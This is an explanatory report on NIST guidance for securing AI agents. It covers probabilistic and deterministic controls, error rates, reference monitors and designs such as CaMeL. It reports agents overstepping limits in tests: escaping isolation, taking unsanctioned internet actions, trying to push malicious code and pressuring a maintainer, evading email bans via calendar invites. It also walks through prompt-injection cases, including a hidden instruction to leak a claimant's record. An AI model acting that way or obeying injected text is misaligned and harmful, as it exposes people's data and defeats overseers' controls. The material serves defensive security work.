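# NIST guidance on security and access control for AI agents: what a federal standard would need to say about probabilistic controls

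## What is a probabilistic control, and why do AI agents depend on them?

An AI agent is a system in which software gives a generative model tools, such as a database query, an email function or a web browser, and the model chooses and takes actions with them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes security standards for federal computer systems, gave much the same description in its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a joint document from October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses almost the same wording. It replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the name federal agencies have used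 for AI since that autumn.

Both versions call the agent's actions "discretionary", and most of the security problem follows from that discretion. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, contrasts agents, which decide what to do while they run, with traditional software, which executes instructions that a programmer fixed beforehand. Agents also work from looser input. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, points out that a click on a button is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. A forwarded email thread with a line of instruction on top gives no such sign, so the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to give it.

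Access control is the rules and mechanisms that determine which actions a system allows on which resources. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, shows the classic version as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is a file or device, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as read or write. For an AI agent, the decision also depends on whom the agent is acting for and when. The enforcement point is the part of the system that allows or blocks the request.

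A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads during its task, such as a web page or a document. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told NIST in its reply to the January request that an agent has "no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions". This attack is much more serious for agents than for chatbots because a manipulated agent can take harmful actions as well as give bad answers.

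### A correspondence agent and its controls

A federal benefits agency might use an AI agent to answer letters and emails from the public. The agent reads each message, looks up the case records it needs, and sends a reply. A claimant could ask about a payment date in a message that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach the record of his former wife, who is also a claimant. The agency wants to prevent the agent from sending one person's record to another.

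The agency has placed nine controls around the agent. Four are deterministic, meaning they always give the same decision for the same request and written rule.

The access token is a signed credential that the agent presents with every request to the case database. The database server verifies the signature and expiry date, then checks the request against the token's permissions. If the token grants only read access, every attempt to alter a record fails. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a plan to build on OAuth, an established standard for such tokens. In August 2026 NIST added that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates them.

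The recipient allowlist sits on the mail server, which sends a reply only if the address belongs to a claimant or representative in the case system. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment, so the agent cannot open other files or programs on the machine. The network rule lets the sandbox connect only to the case database and the mail server. Anthropic describes such limits as holding "regardless of what the model decides to attempt".

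But none of the four controls protects against the white line of text. The token lets the agent read both records, because the agent must be able to answer anyone who writes. The man's address is on the allowlist, the reply goes out by the permitted route, and the agent never leaves its sandbox.

The agency could stop this particular attack by issuing a new token for each message, valid only for the sender's own case. But the agent then couldn't answer a lawyer with six clients, a mother asking about her son's claim, or anyone whose appeal joins two cases. Under the usual principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply this principle to an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Until someone can, the agent will have more access than the agency intends, and the agency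 has to cover the difference with controls that rely on judgment.

Those are the probabilistic controls, which make the intended decision only with some probability. The correspondence agent has five.

The simplest control is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions: "never disclose another person's record". The model receives it as text, in the same stream as the letter, and usually obeys it. The model's developer has also trained it to ignore orders that turn up inside documents, by rewarding it for doing so over many practice cases. Before the agent reads anything, an input classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, scores each message for signs of hidden instructions, and software holds back any message that scores above a threshold. Another model reads the agent's draft reply and approves or rejects it. The final control is an official who clicks "send".

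A civil servant who reviews an agent's actions is a probabilistic control, as a classifier is, because the official is usually but not always right. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue," in which a user whose agent takes hundreds of actions in a session gets into the habit of clicking through the prompts. South expects people to approve requests just as reflexively once they face thousands of them.

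Some of these controls are enforced deterministically. For example, the mail server can refuse every reply that lacks an approval. This guarantees that a check took place, but the accuracy of the check still depends on the model or official who made it.

In its January request, NIST groups controls by whether they sit in the model, in the system around it, or with a human overseer, rather than by whether they are probabilistic. Prompt engineering, which is the writing of instructions, therefore falls in the same category as restrictions on data and tools. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise list written instructions and strict network allowlists together as technical controls. In *Response to NIST/CAISI Request for Information*, Nicholls (2026) proposed that NIST give probabilistic controls their own name.

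### Misses and false alarms

A probabilistic control can miss an attack or flag something harmless, so it takes two numbers to describe how well it works. In a hypothetical test, the agency runs its input classifier on 10,000 messages, 100 of which it has seeded with hidden instructions.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with hidden instructions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
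| Ordinary message | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of inputs or actions the control should have blocked that it let through, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs or actions it blocked or flagged, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The denominator for each rate is the total of its own row.

Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of the classifier. It made the right decision on 9,896 of the 10,000 messages, or 98.96%. If the agency switched it off and let everything through, the decision would be right for all 9,900 ordinary messages, or 99%. Having no protection would therefore score higher than a control that catches 95 attacks in 100, because attacks are rare. Their rarity also explains why 99 of the 194 blocked messages are harmless, although the false alarm rate is only 1%. Somebody has to read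 those 99 messages, and in a busy office that person is likely to start releasing them unread.

If the agency lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more attacks but also holds up more ordinary mail. A vendor who quotes only a miss rate has therefore disclosed very little, since a classifier that blocked every message would have a miss rate of zero.

### The reference monitor

Computer security's demanding standard for enforcement mechanisms comes from the same Air Force report. Around 1970 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did nothing about what Anderson called the malicious user, a person with legitimate access who writes a program to reach data beyond his clearance. The correspondence agent is in a similar position, because it has legitimate access and a hostile letter-writer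 tries to act through it.

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of what the user may do each time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program. He set three requirements for it.

The check must be tamperproof, since one that an attacker can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any programs allowed to skip it become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in every case. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) equates this last condition with being capable of proof. He did not think attack tests could replace it. When testers fail to break in, he wrote, the system's security is still unknown.

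Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it worked on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

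NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry that draws on Anderson's report, extends the idea of a reference monitor to any mechanism that enforces a constraint. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, repeats the requirements almost word for word in control AC-25. However, CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the control is in none of the baselines, the default sets for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm, so an agency has a reference monitor only if it decides to add one.

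Suppose that only the correspondence agent's own instructions and training protect the former wife's record from the white line of text. This arrangement fails all of Anderson's requirements. The attacker cannot change the model's parameters, but his words enter the same stream as the agency's rule and can change how the model applies it, so the mechanism is open to tampering. No separate check has to run before the model uses a tool. If the model weighs whether a reply discloses too much, it does so within the computation that produces the reply. As for size, GCOS III was too big at 300,000 instructions, and a large language model has billions of parameters whose combined effect nobody can work through case by case.

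The second model, which approves replies, does somewhat better. Ordinary software can force every reply through it, so it is always invoked. But to judge whose record belongs in a reply, it has to read the letter or something derived from the letter, which exposes it to the attacker's words. It is also much too large to verify. The token check on the database server comes far closer to what Anderson wanted because it runs on a machine the agent cannot alter, it runs on every query, and its code can be short enough for a programmer to read in full.

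### How each kind of control fails

Deterministic controls also fail, sometimes badly. The mail server may have a bug, or an administrator may enter a wildcard in the allowlist that admits every address at a commercial mail provider. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which models under evaluation got around their isolation controls and reached other organisations' systems.

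A deterministic control can also work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. Bhushan's main example is a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project, and another began a campaign to persuade a project's maintainer to grant approval. The sandbox worked as designed, but the permissions were wider than the testers had intended, so no agent had to escape.

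Anthropic gave NIST some less conspicuous examples. An agent without email access finds it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is permitted to read. The man's letter to the benefits agency is similar, because every deterministic check returns the correct result under its rule, but the record still goes to the wrong person.

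An error means something different in each kind of control. If the mail server sends to an address that is not on the allowlist, it has a fault that an engineer can find and repair, and that error will not recur. If the rule itself was mistaken, an official can rewrite it. The input classifier, however, may be working properly when it misses 5 attacks in 100, a rate its makers measured and expected. Retraining may lower the rate to 2 in 100, but the makers have no repair that would eliminate the errors.

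An error rate can also obscure the difference between random and systematic failures. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same letter can produce a proper reply in one run and a disclosure in another. The British figure of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, includes some of this random variation, mixed with differences between the models. A failure is systematic when the control gets a certain input wrong every time, perhaps because the text is in a language that was scarce in its training data.

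Suppose the agency tests its approving model on 100 draft replies, each of which discloses the wrong person's record, and submits every draft 100 times. The model wrongly approves 200 of the 10,000 submissions, a miss rate of 2%. The miss rate would be the same whether the model approved each draft twice or approved two drafts every time and never approved the other 98.

Random and systematic misses are very different for an attacker. If misses are purely random, he needs 50 attempts on average to get one record out, which gives the agency an average of 49 failed attempts in which to notice him. If they are systematic, he needs to find only one of the two drafts that work, and every copy of it will then succeed.

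The remedies differ as well. The agency could run the approving model three times on each reply and block the reply if any answer is a rejection. If misses are random and independent, this lowers the miss rate from 2% to 8 in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02), though it will also hold up more legitimate replies. The miss rate stays at 2% if the misses come from the two bad drafts. To find those drafts, the agency has to test a wider range of inputs, because repeating the old ones won't reveal them.

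Making a model repeatable does not turn it into a deterministic control. An operator can set a language model always to choose its most probable next word, which removes most of the variation between runs but leaves systematic errors in place. Many classifiers already give the same letter the same score every time. They are still probabilistic controls, because no written rule specifies which letters they will pass, and their miss rate depends on which letters arrive. When NIST, NSA and CISA refer to the "nondeterministic nature" of agents, the phrase covers variation between runs but not these repeatable errors.

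## What does NIST guidance say about controls on AI agents today?

Since January 2026, NIST has issued a request for information, a concept paper, two blog posts, a set of voluntary practices and a draft taxonomy that deal with AI agents. It is also preparing a version of its control catalogue for them. None of this binds federal agencies, which must instead follow the general catalogue, SP 800-53. Its current revision dates from 2020, before agents of this kind were in use.

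### How a NIST document gains force

NIST's publications are binding only if a law, a White House policy or a contract makes them so, because NIST is not a regulator. For federal agencies, the obligation starts with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The Act requires each agency head to protect the agency's systems and comply with the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), a short series that NIST writes and the Secretary of Commerce approves.

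Under FIPS 199, an agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to the harm that a loss of each would do. Under FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings becomes the level of the whole system, and the agency must start from the matching baseline of SP 800-53 controls. The benefits agency with the correspondence agent would probably rate its system moderate, since a leaked record could do a claimant serious but seldom catastrophic harm. The White House budget office directs agencies to apply NIST's other guidelines in Circular A-130. National security systems follow separate rules.

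SP 800-53 is a catalog of controls in 20 families. An agency starts with its baseline, adds or drops controls with reasons, and fills in the blanks NIST left. For example, AC-7, on failed logons, leaves blank the number of consecutive failed attempts and the period in which they occur. The agency writes the result into the system's security plan, and an assessor tests the system against that plan. A voluntary recommendation can become a requirement this way, because once an agency copies it into its plan, the assessor checks for it.

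The assessor works from a companion document, SP 800-53A, which breaks each control into statements that are either true of the system or not. She reads documents, interviews staff and tests the mechanisms, then records each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" covers known weaknesses as well as cases where she could not get enough information to decide.

The assessor's report goes to the authorizing official, a senior manager who answers for the system's risk. He also receives the security plan and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. If he accepts the remaining risk, he signs the authorization to operate, without which the system may not run. He can sign despite several "other than satisfied" findings, so federal practice does leave room for imperfect controls. But he must judge for himself how imperfect they may be, and each finding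 is recorded only as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied."

The catalogue and its baselines are voluntary for private companies unless they sell to the government. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, bases its requirements on those baselines, and a contract can impose them on any other supplier.

### Two access controls and an error rate

AC-3, access enforcement, is in all three baselines. It requires a system to enforce "approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources" in line with the organisation's policy, and the assessor determines whether the system does. AC-6, least privilege, is in the moderate and high baselines. It allows only the access necessary for assigned tasks, both for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits AI agents well.

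Neither AC-3 nor AC-7 has a blank for a failure rate. An agency cannot, for example, write in AC-3 that its system enforces authorizations in 98 cases out of 100. AC-7 does have blanks for numbers, but those numbers are settings. If the agency writes five, the account locks after the fifth wrong password every time.

This causes no trouble for a deterministic control. Suppose the assessor tries to send replies through the benefits agency's mail server to 20 addresses not on the allowlist, and the server blocks all 20. She records "satisfied", and she has good reason to expect the server to block the next such address because it applies the same written rule to every address.

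The approving model, which reads each draft reply before it is sent, is harder to assess. One version wrongly approves the same 2 drafts out of 100 every time. If the assessor submits all 100, two get through, and on a strict reading of the control the finding is "other than satisfied". A model that approved all 100 would receive the same finding. If she instead picks 20 drafts at random, she has a 64% chance of missing both bad ones (80/100 × 79/99) and having no failure to report. SP 800-53A grades testing by depth and coverage, from basic to comprehensive, but leaves the number of trials to the organisation. The finding can therefore depend as much on her sample size as on the quality of the control.

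The agency could avoid the difficulty by counting only the token and the allowlist as its access enforcement. AC-3 would then be "satisfied" even if the agent sent the former wife's record to her ex-husband, because the system would have enforced every authorization the agency had approved. AC-6 is more relevant, but it does not specify whether "assigned tasks" means the agent's whole job, which requires access to every case, or only the letter it is working on.

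### The January request and the identity project

The January 2026 request for information came from the NIST centre that works with AI companies on security and testing, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes most chatbots. It also set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, leaving three categories of risk.

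The first is attack through data, either while a developer trains the model or while the model is in use. The claimant's white line of text is an example. The second is a backdoor that someone has deliberately placed in the model. The third is harm without any attack. An uncompromised model can pursue the wrong objective, or game its instructions by following their letter while defeating their purpose. For example, the correspondence agent might send a woman her ex-husband's file because it contained the answer to her question.

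Access control helps to a different degree in each of these cases. A filter for hidden instructions, for example, doesn't help in the third case, because the woman's letter contains none. A read-only token limits the damage in all three.

NIST asked respondents which controls work, how mature they are, and how much their effectiveness varies with the model's capability, the tools it has and where it runs. It also asked whether some established cybersecurity practices might not suit agents, and whether there were lessons from fields outside AI and cybersecurity. In these questions NIST treated effectiveness as a matter of degree, which it does not do in the catalogue, but it did not ask how effective a control would need to be. Comments closed on 9 March, and Anthropic and Nicholls were among those who replied.

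In February NIST brought the request and other work together under an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative includes listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. It also includes NIST research on authentication for agents and on security evaluations that could help buyers compare products.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds working examples from commercial products, published a concept paper the same month. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed to show how existing identity standards can distinguish an agent from a person, link it to the user it works for, limit what it may do and log what it did. They also want to track where the agent's inputs came from, so that a policy can treat an action differently when it results from an outsider's text. They asked which controls help prevent prompt injection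 and, assuming that prevention will sometimes fail, which can reduce the damage afterward.

The project would produce a practice guide, which describes an example but sets no requirements. Its first phase covers agents used inside an enterprise, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or write software. Booth and colleagues left public-facing agents for possible later phases, so the first phase might not cover the correspondence agent, which accepts mail from anyone.

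The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk he was to give on 10 November about the project's next steps. NIST published some of its interpretation of the comments earlier, in *Back to the Future*, a 27 August blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. They wrote that agents raise security problems that "model-only" guardrails, which rely on the model's own behaviour, "are not yet fully equipped to solve". They attributed part of the difficulty to "probabilistic reasoning", which leads agents to try several routes to a goal and to use unexpected tools or data.

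Fisher and Galluzzo's remedies are mostly deterministic. They say an organisation should stop lending staff passwords to agents, replace long-lived keys with tokens that expire quickly, and make each token as narrow as the task allows. They mention newer extensions of OAuth, the token standard, that could help narrow tokens. With Rich Authorization Requests, the software asks for permission to perform a specific action when it needs it, instead of receiving broad permission in advance. Transaction Tokens is meant to ensure that an agent handing work to a second agent passes on less authority than it holds.

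They did not present tight permissions as a complete answer, warning that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. They also shared Anthropic's concern about consent fatigue. All of this supports narrowing an agent's access before relying on its judgment. But a blog post is not official guidance, and they based their view on experience and argument, not measurements.

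A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October. It covers the principles behind a durable identity system for agents, as promised in the August post. The practice guide has not been published yet.

### The overlay project

NIST opened its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project with a concept paper in August 2025. An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls tailored to one kind of system. Of NIST's current work, these overlays come closest to a standard that an assessor could apply to an agent.

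The federal switch from "AI" to "SI" comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The project became COSIS on 20 October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but documents already issued kept their old wording, so papers from before and after that autumn use different names for the same things. In SP 800-53, "SI" was already the prefix for the System and Information Integrity family of controls, so a control such as SI-15 has no special connection with AI.

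NIST's COSAiS project covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single agent as a system that makes decisions and acts towards complex goals with limited human supervision. It describes a multi-agent system as several such agents that coordinate their actions. Coordination matters for access control because an agent with few permissions may be able to get one with more permissions to act for it.

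Progress has been slow. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or ranks job applicants. In that outline, NIST postponed the first full drafts to April to June 2026 and put agents in the last of five volumes. It expected to issue the remaining drafts during 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". On 2 December 2026, the January outline was still the latest document on the project's page, which listed no draft of an agent overlay.

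The outline suggests how NIST might treat agents. The drafters assume that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. For each control, they can change the requirement, fill in one of the blanks, or add to the discussion, which is the explanatory text that accompanies a control in the catalogue. In the sample table, they added discussion to all eleven controls, filled in a blank for one of them (vulnerability scanning), and changed no requirements.

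Least privilege (AC-6) is among the eleven. In the new discussion text, NIST advises organisations to find the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", which treats models as well as people as holders of permissions. The advice is useful, but the requirements of AC-6 would not change, since discussion text explains a control and gives assessors no new statement to test. If NIST takes the same approach in the agent volume, assessors will still have only two possible findings for a probabilistic control. The sample is small, though, and NIST invited readers to propose controls that the catalogue lacks.

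Two other entries in the outline bear on error rates. SA-15(1), one of the eleven, requires a developer to define quality metrics at the start of a project and later show that the product meets them. A miss rate could be such a metric, although others would have to choose the metric and the pass mark. SI-10(3), on a longer list of candidates, requires a system to behave in a "predictable and documented manner" when it receives invalid input. Ordinary software can do this by rejecting a date whose month is 13. A language model that receives a letter with a hidden instruction can at best have a documented failure rate, and the agent overlay would have to specify whether that counts as predictable.

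NIST states that organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays" and may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. An overlay would become binding as other guidance does, when an agency writes it into a security plan or the White House budget office directs agencies to use it.

### The October practices and the companies

While the overlays were pending, incidents at AI developers drew attention to agents that get out of control during training and testing. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the November announcement of the resulting report, lists monitoring, evidence collection and how to divide responsibility between developers and users as areas for further work.

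The joint document from October sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also help those who deploy such agents. The agencies say they went beyond ordinary cybersecurity advice because agents are "nondeterministic" and can act on their own.

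Much of the first practice, on technical controls, is familiar. It recommends that developers give agents the least access the task needs, run them on infrastructure that is discarded after use, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Developers should also write down in advance how they will respond to particular kinds of misbehaviour, automate the enforcement of that policy, and be able to stop an agent quickly. These recommendations make most sense on the assumption that the model's own restraint will sometimes fail. A later practice covers checking that the monitors work, for the same reason.

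NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but they set no pass mark for these tests. A developer whose monitor caught 60% of the attacks and one whose monitor caught 99% would both have followed the recommendation. The practices are also hard to fit into an agency's assessment. Their cross-references mostly lead to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes, so someone would have to translate the practices into SP 800-53 controls before an assessor could record a finding. The definition of an incident also leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, which is the main threat to the benefits agency.

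The White House has a separate timetable for the largest developers. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards are part of a set of voluntary commitments and would not by themselves change what a federal agency has to show before it runs an agent. But auditors need criteria, and the standards could be the first federally backed text to define adequate control of an advanced AI system.

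### The draft taxonomy and the limits of mitigation

NIST's newest document on the subject is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of attacks that NIST also numbers SP 2400-102. It came out as a draft on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and describes mitigations. Earlier editions dealt with machine learning in general. NIST says this one focuses on attacks against agents and includes a new index of them, and intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

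The index may matter more than it seems to. In the overlay outline, NIST went through the attacks in the previous edition one by one and matched them with SP 800-53 controls. An agent overlay made the same way would need a list of attacks on agents, and the draft supplies one. An agency can use a taxonomy to learn what can go wrong and what may help, but the taxonomy is a poor guide to how much protection is enough, because that depends on the system and on the harm a failure would do.

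Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and co-author of the taxonomy, has made the plainest statements about the limits of the mitigations. When the taxonomy's previous edition appeared in March 2025, he said that the "number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques", Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported. In May 2026 he went further with a mathematical proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

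The proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST explained in June that the proof extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that a consistent theory built on a finite set of axioms cannot prove some mathematical truths. Adding an axiom to cover one of those truths still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev showed that guardrails have the same limitation. A developer can block each harmful prompt once it is discovered, but another will always work, because human language allows unlimited ways to phrase a request and no list of rules can anticipate them all.

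NIST could not sensibly write a federal standard that requires a model's guardrails to stop all attacks, because the theorem implies that no vendor could comply. But the theorem establishes only that a successful prompt exists. It does not estimate how many prompts an attacker would have to try or give a method for finding one that works. The theorem is true of a guardrail that fails once in ten attempts and of one that fails once in ten million. It also does not show that checks outside the model, such as a read-only token, would fail.

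Vassilev concludes from the proof that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding the next successful prompt take more resources than attackers have. A one-time assessment that records a control as "satisfied" fits poorly with this advice, because the guardrail's security depends on work that continues after the assessment. The paper is a scientist's publication and not NIST guidance, although NIST publicised it as support for moving away from a "one and done" model of security.

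### Error rates

NIST has set no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate for any control on an AI agent. Its digital identity guidelines do set a limit of this kind, on how often a biometric system may accept the wrong person. For agent controls, a rate means little until someone has decided which attacks the test must include, whether testers may adapt them to the defence, how many trials are enough, and whether a change of model voids the old result. Those questions are still open.

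Suppose a vendor tells the benefits agency its approving model misses 2% of improper disclosures. SP 800-53 allows the authorizing official to accept or reject that figure, but no federal text helps him judge whether 2% is low enough for a system that holds claimants' records, or whether the vendor's measurement would still be valid if a letter-writer were hostile.

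## How much can deterministic controls guarantee?

An agency that cannot judge a vendor's 2% miss rate can try to depend on it less by setting limits that hold however the model behaves. In support of such limits, Anthropic told NIST that when a model falls for an injected instruction, "the failure is identical" whether it happens in a tight sandbox or in an environment with broad file access and stored credentials, but the consequences differ.

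### Limits around the agent

A token guarantees that the server will refuse any request outside the token's scope or after its expiry. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends narrow tokens that expire quickly in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), as does NIST's August blog post. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) advised that most agents' tokens should expire within minutes, but the foundation's members had seen tokens in production that lasted four months.

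The guarantee holds only if the server checks every request, the agency wrote the scope correctly, and the agent can't obtain another credential. Expiry mainly limits how long a thief can use a copied token. It does little when someone misleads the agent while its token is valid, and the correspondence agent has a valid token whenever it reads a letter.

A sandbox guarantees that the agent can touch only the files and programs inside it, provided the isolation software has no flaw the agent can exploit. Memory needs to be isolated too, because many agents keep notes between tasks. A hostile letter that passes a filter can plant a false note that the agent acts on weeks later. Anthropic recommends isolating each session's memory. If the benefits agency discards the sandbox and the notes after every reply, a letter can affect only the reply to it.

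Egress rules, such as the agency's network rule, limit where data can go from the sandbox. The agent can't upload a record to a stranger's website, even if it follows an injected instruction to do so. This holds only if the rule covers every route out and no permitted destination forwards the data. The mail server forwards data by design, so the agency also needs the recipient allowlist.

A policy check on each tool call can be more specific. In a sample rule from the Coalition for Secure AI for an agent that processes invoices, a gateway allows a payment only if the agent has the invoice role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. As long as every payment passes through the gateway, the gateway blocks payments when it fails, and the supplier list is sound, no single payment can exceed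 the limit or go to an unlisted supplier. But twenty payments of 4,900 would all pass unless the rule also limited the number of payments. And if a model produces the risk score, the rule includes a probabilistic control.

Under all four limits, a hijacked agent can still do anything a properly working one could do. To prevent that, a designer has to stop hostile text from determining which permitted actions the agent takes.

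### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known attempt. It builds on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

The planning model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step involves understanding a document, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a name, which the interpreter stores in a variable. The planning model never sees that value, so nothing in the document can add a step to the program.

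In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the program reads a chat channel, has the reading model extract Bob's email address, and sends him a message about a meeting at three. A stranger who posts in the channel can't make the agent do anything else, but he can post a false address for Bob, and the program would send the message there.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop the message to the false address. It would also stop the message if the address were genuine, because the label records only where the address came from.

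The guarantee assumes that the request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written accurate labels and suitable policies.

### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, where attackers have planted instructions in the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% of runs with one model and 71% with the other when its policy checks were off, but only 37.5% with both when they were on. Attacks succeeded in none of the 588 attacked runs that finished with the checks on, and in 5 of 622 with them off.

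The percentages are rough because there were only sixteen tasks, but completion fell by almost half with both models. Most of the protection seems to have come from separating planning from reading, while the policies seem to have caused most of the drop in completion. But AgentDojo favours the separation, because in about two-thirds of the banking attacks the attacker wanted an action that the plan would never have included. Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file requested, which gave control back to the attacker.

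*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 15 downloadable models, most of them small. The comparison included Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, three designs in which the agent's own model writes the permissions or the plan that software then enforces. The last column counts tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

| Design | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
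|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. Part of the loss came from weak planning models and would shrink with stronger ones. One of the weak models failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs.

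Software enforced the rules in Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT exactly, yet hundreds of attacks succeeded because a model had written rules that permitted them. An assessor who examined only the enforcement would find a deterministic control, even though its miss rate depends on the model that wrote the rules.

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, avoids this by having ordinary code derive the rules from the tools' descriptions. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any data. The code then blocks an action unless its recipient, amount or other target appears word for word in the user's request or the user confirms it. CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. It also doesn't constrain the text of messages, which is where the correspondence agent would disclose a record.

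### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked the first, which coordinated the others, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The second agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and the first put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the text lost its label when it passed between them.

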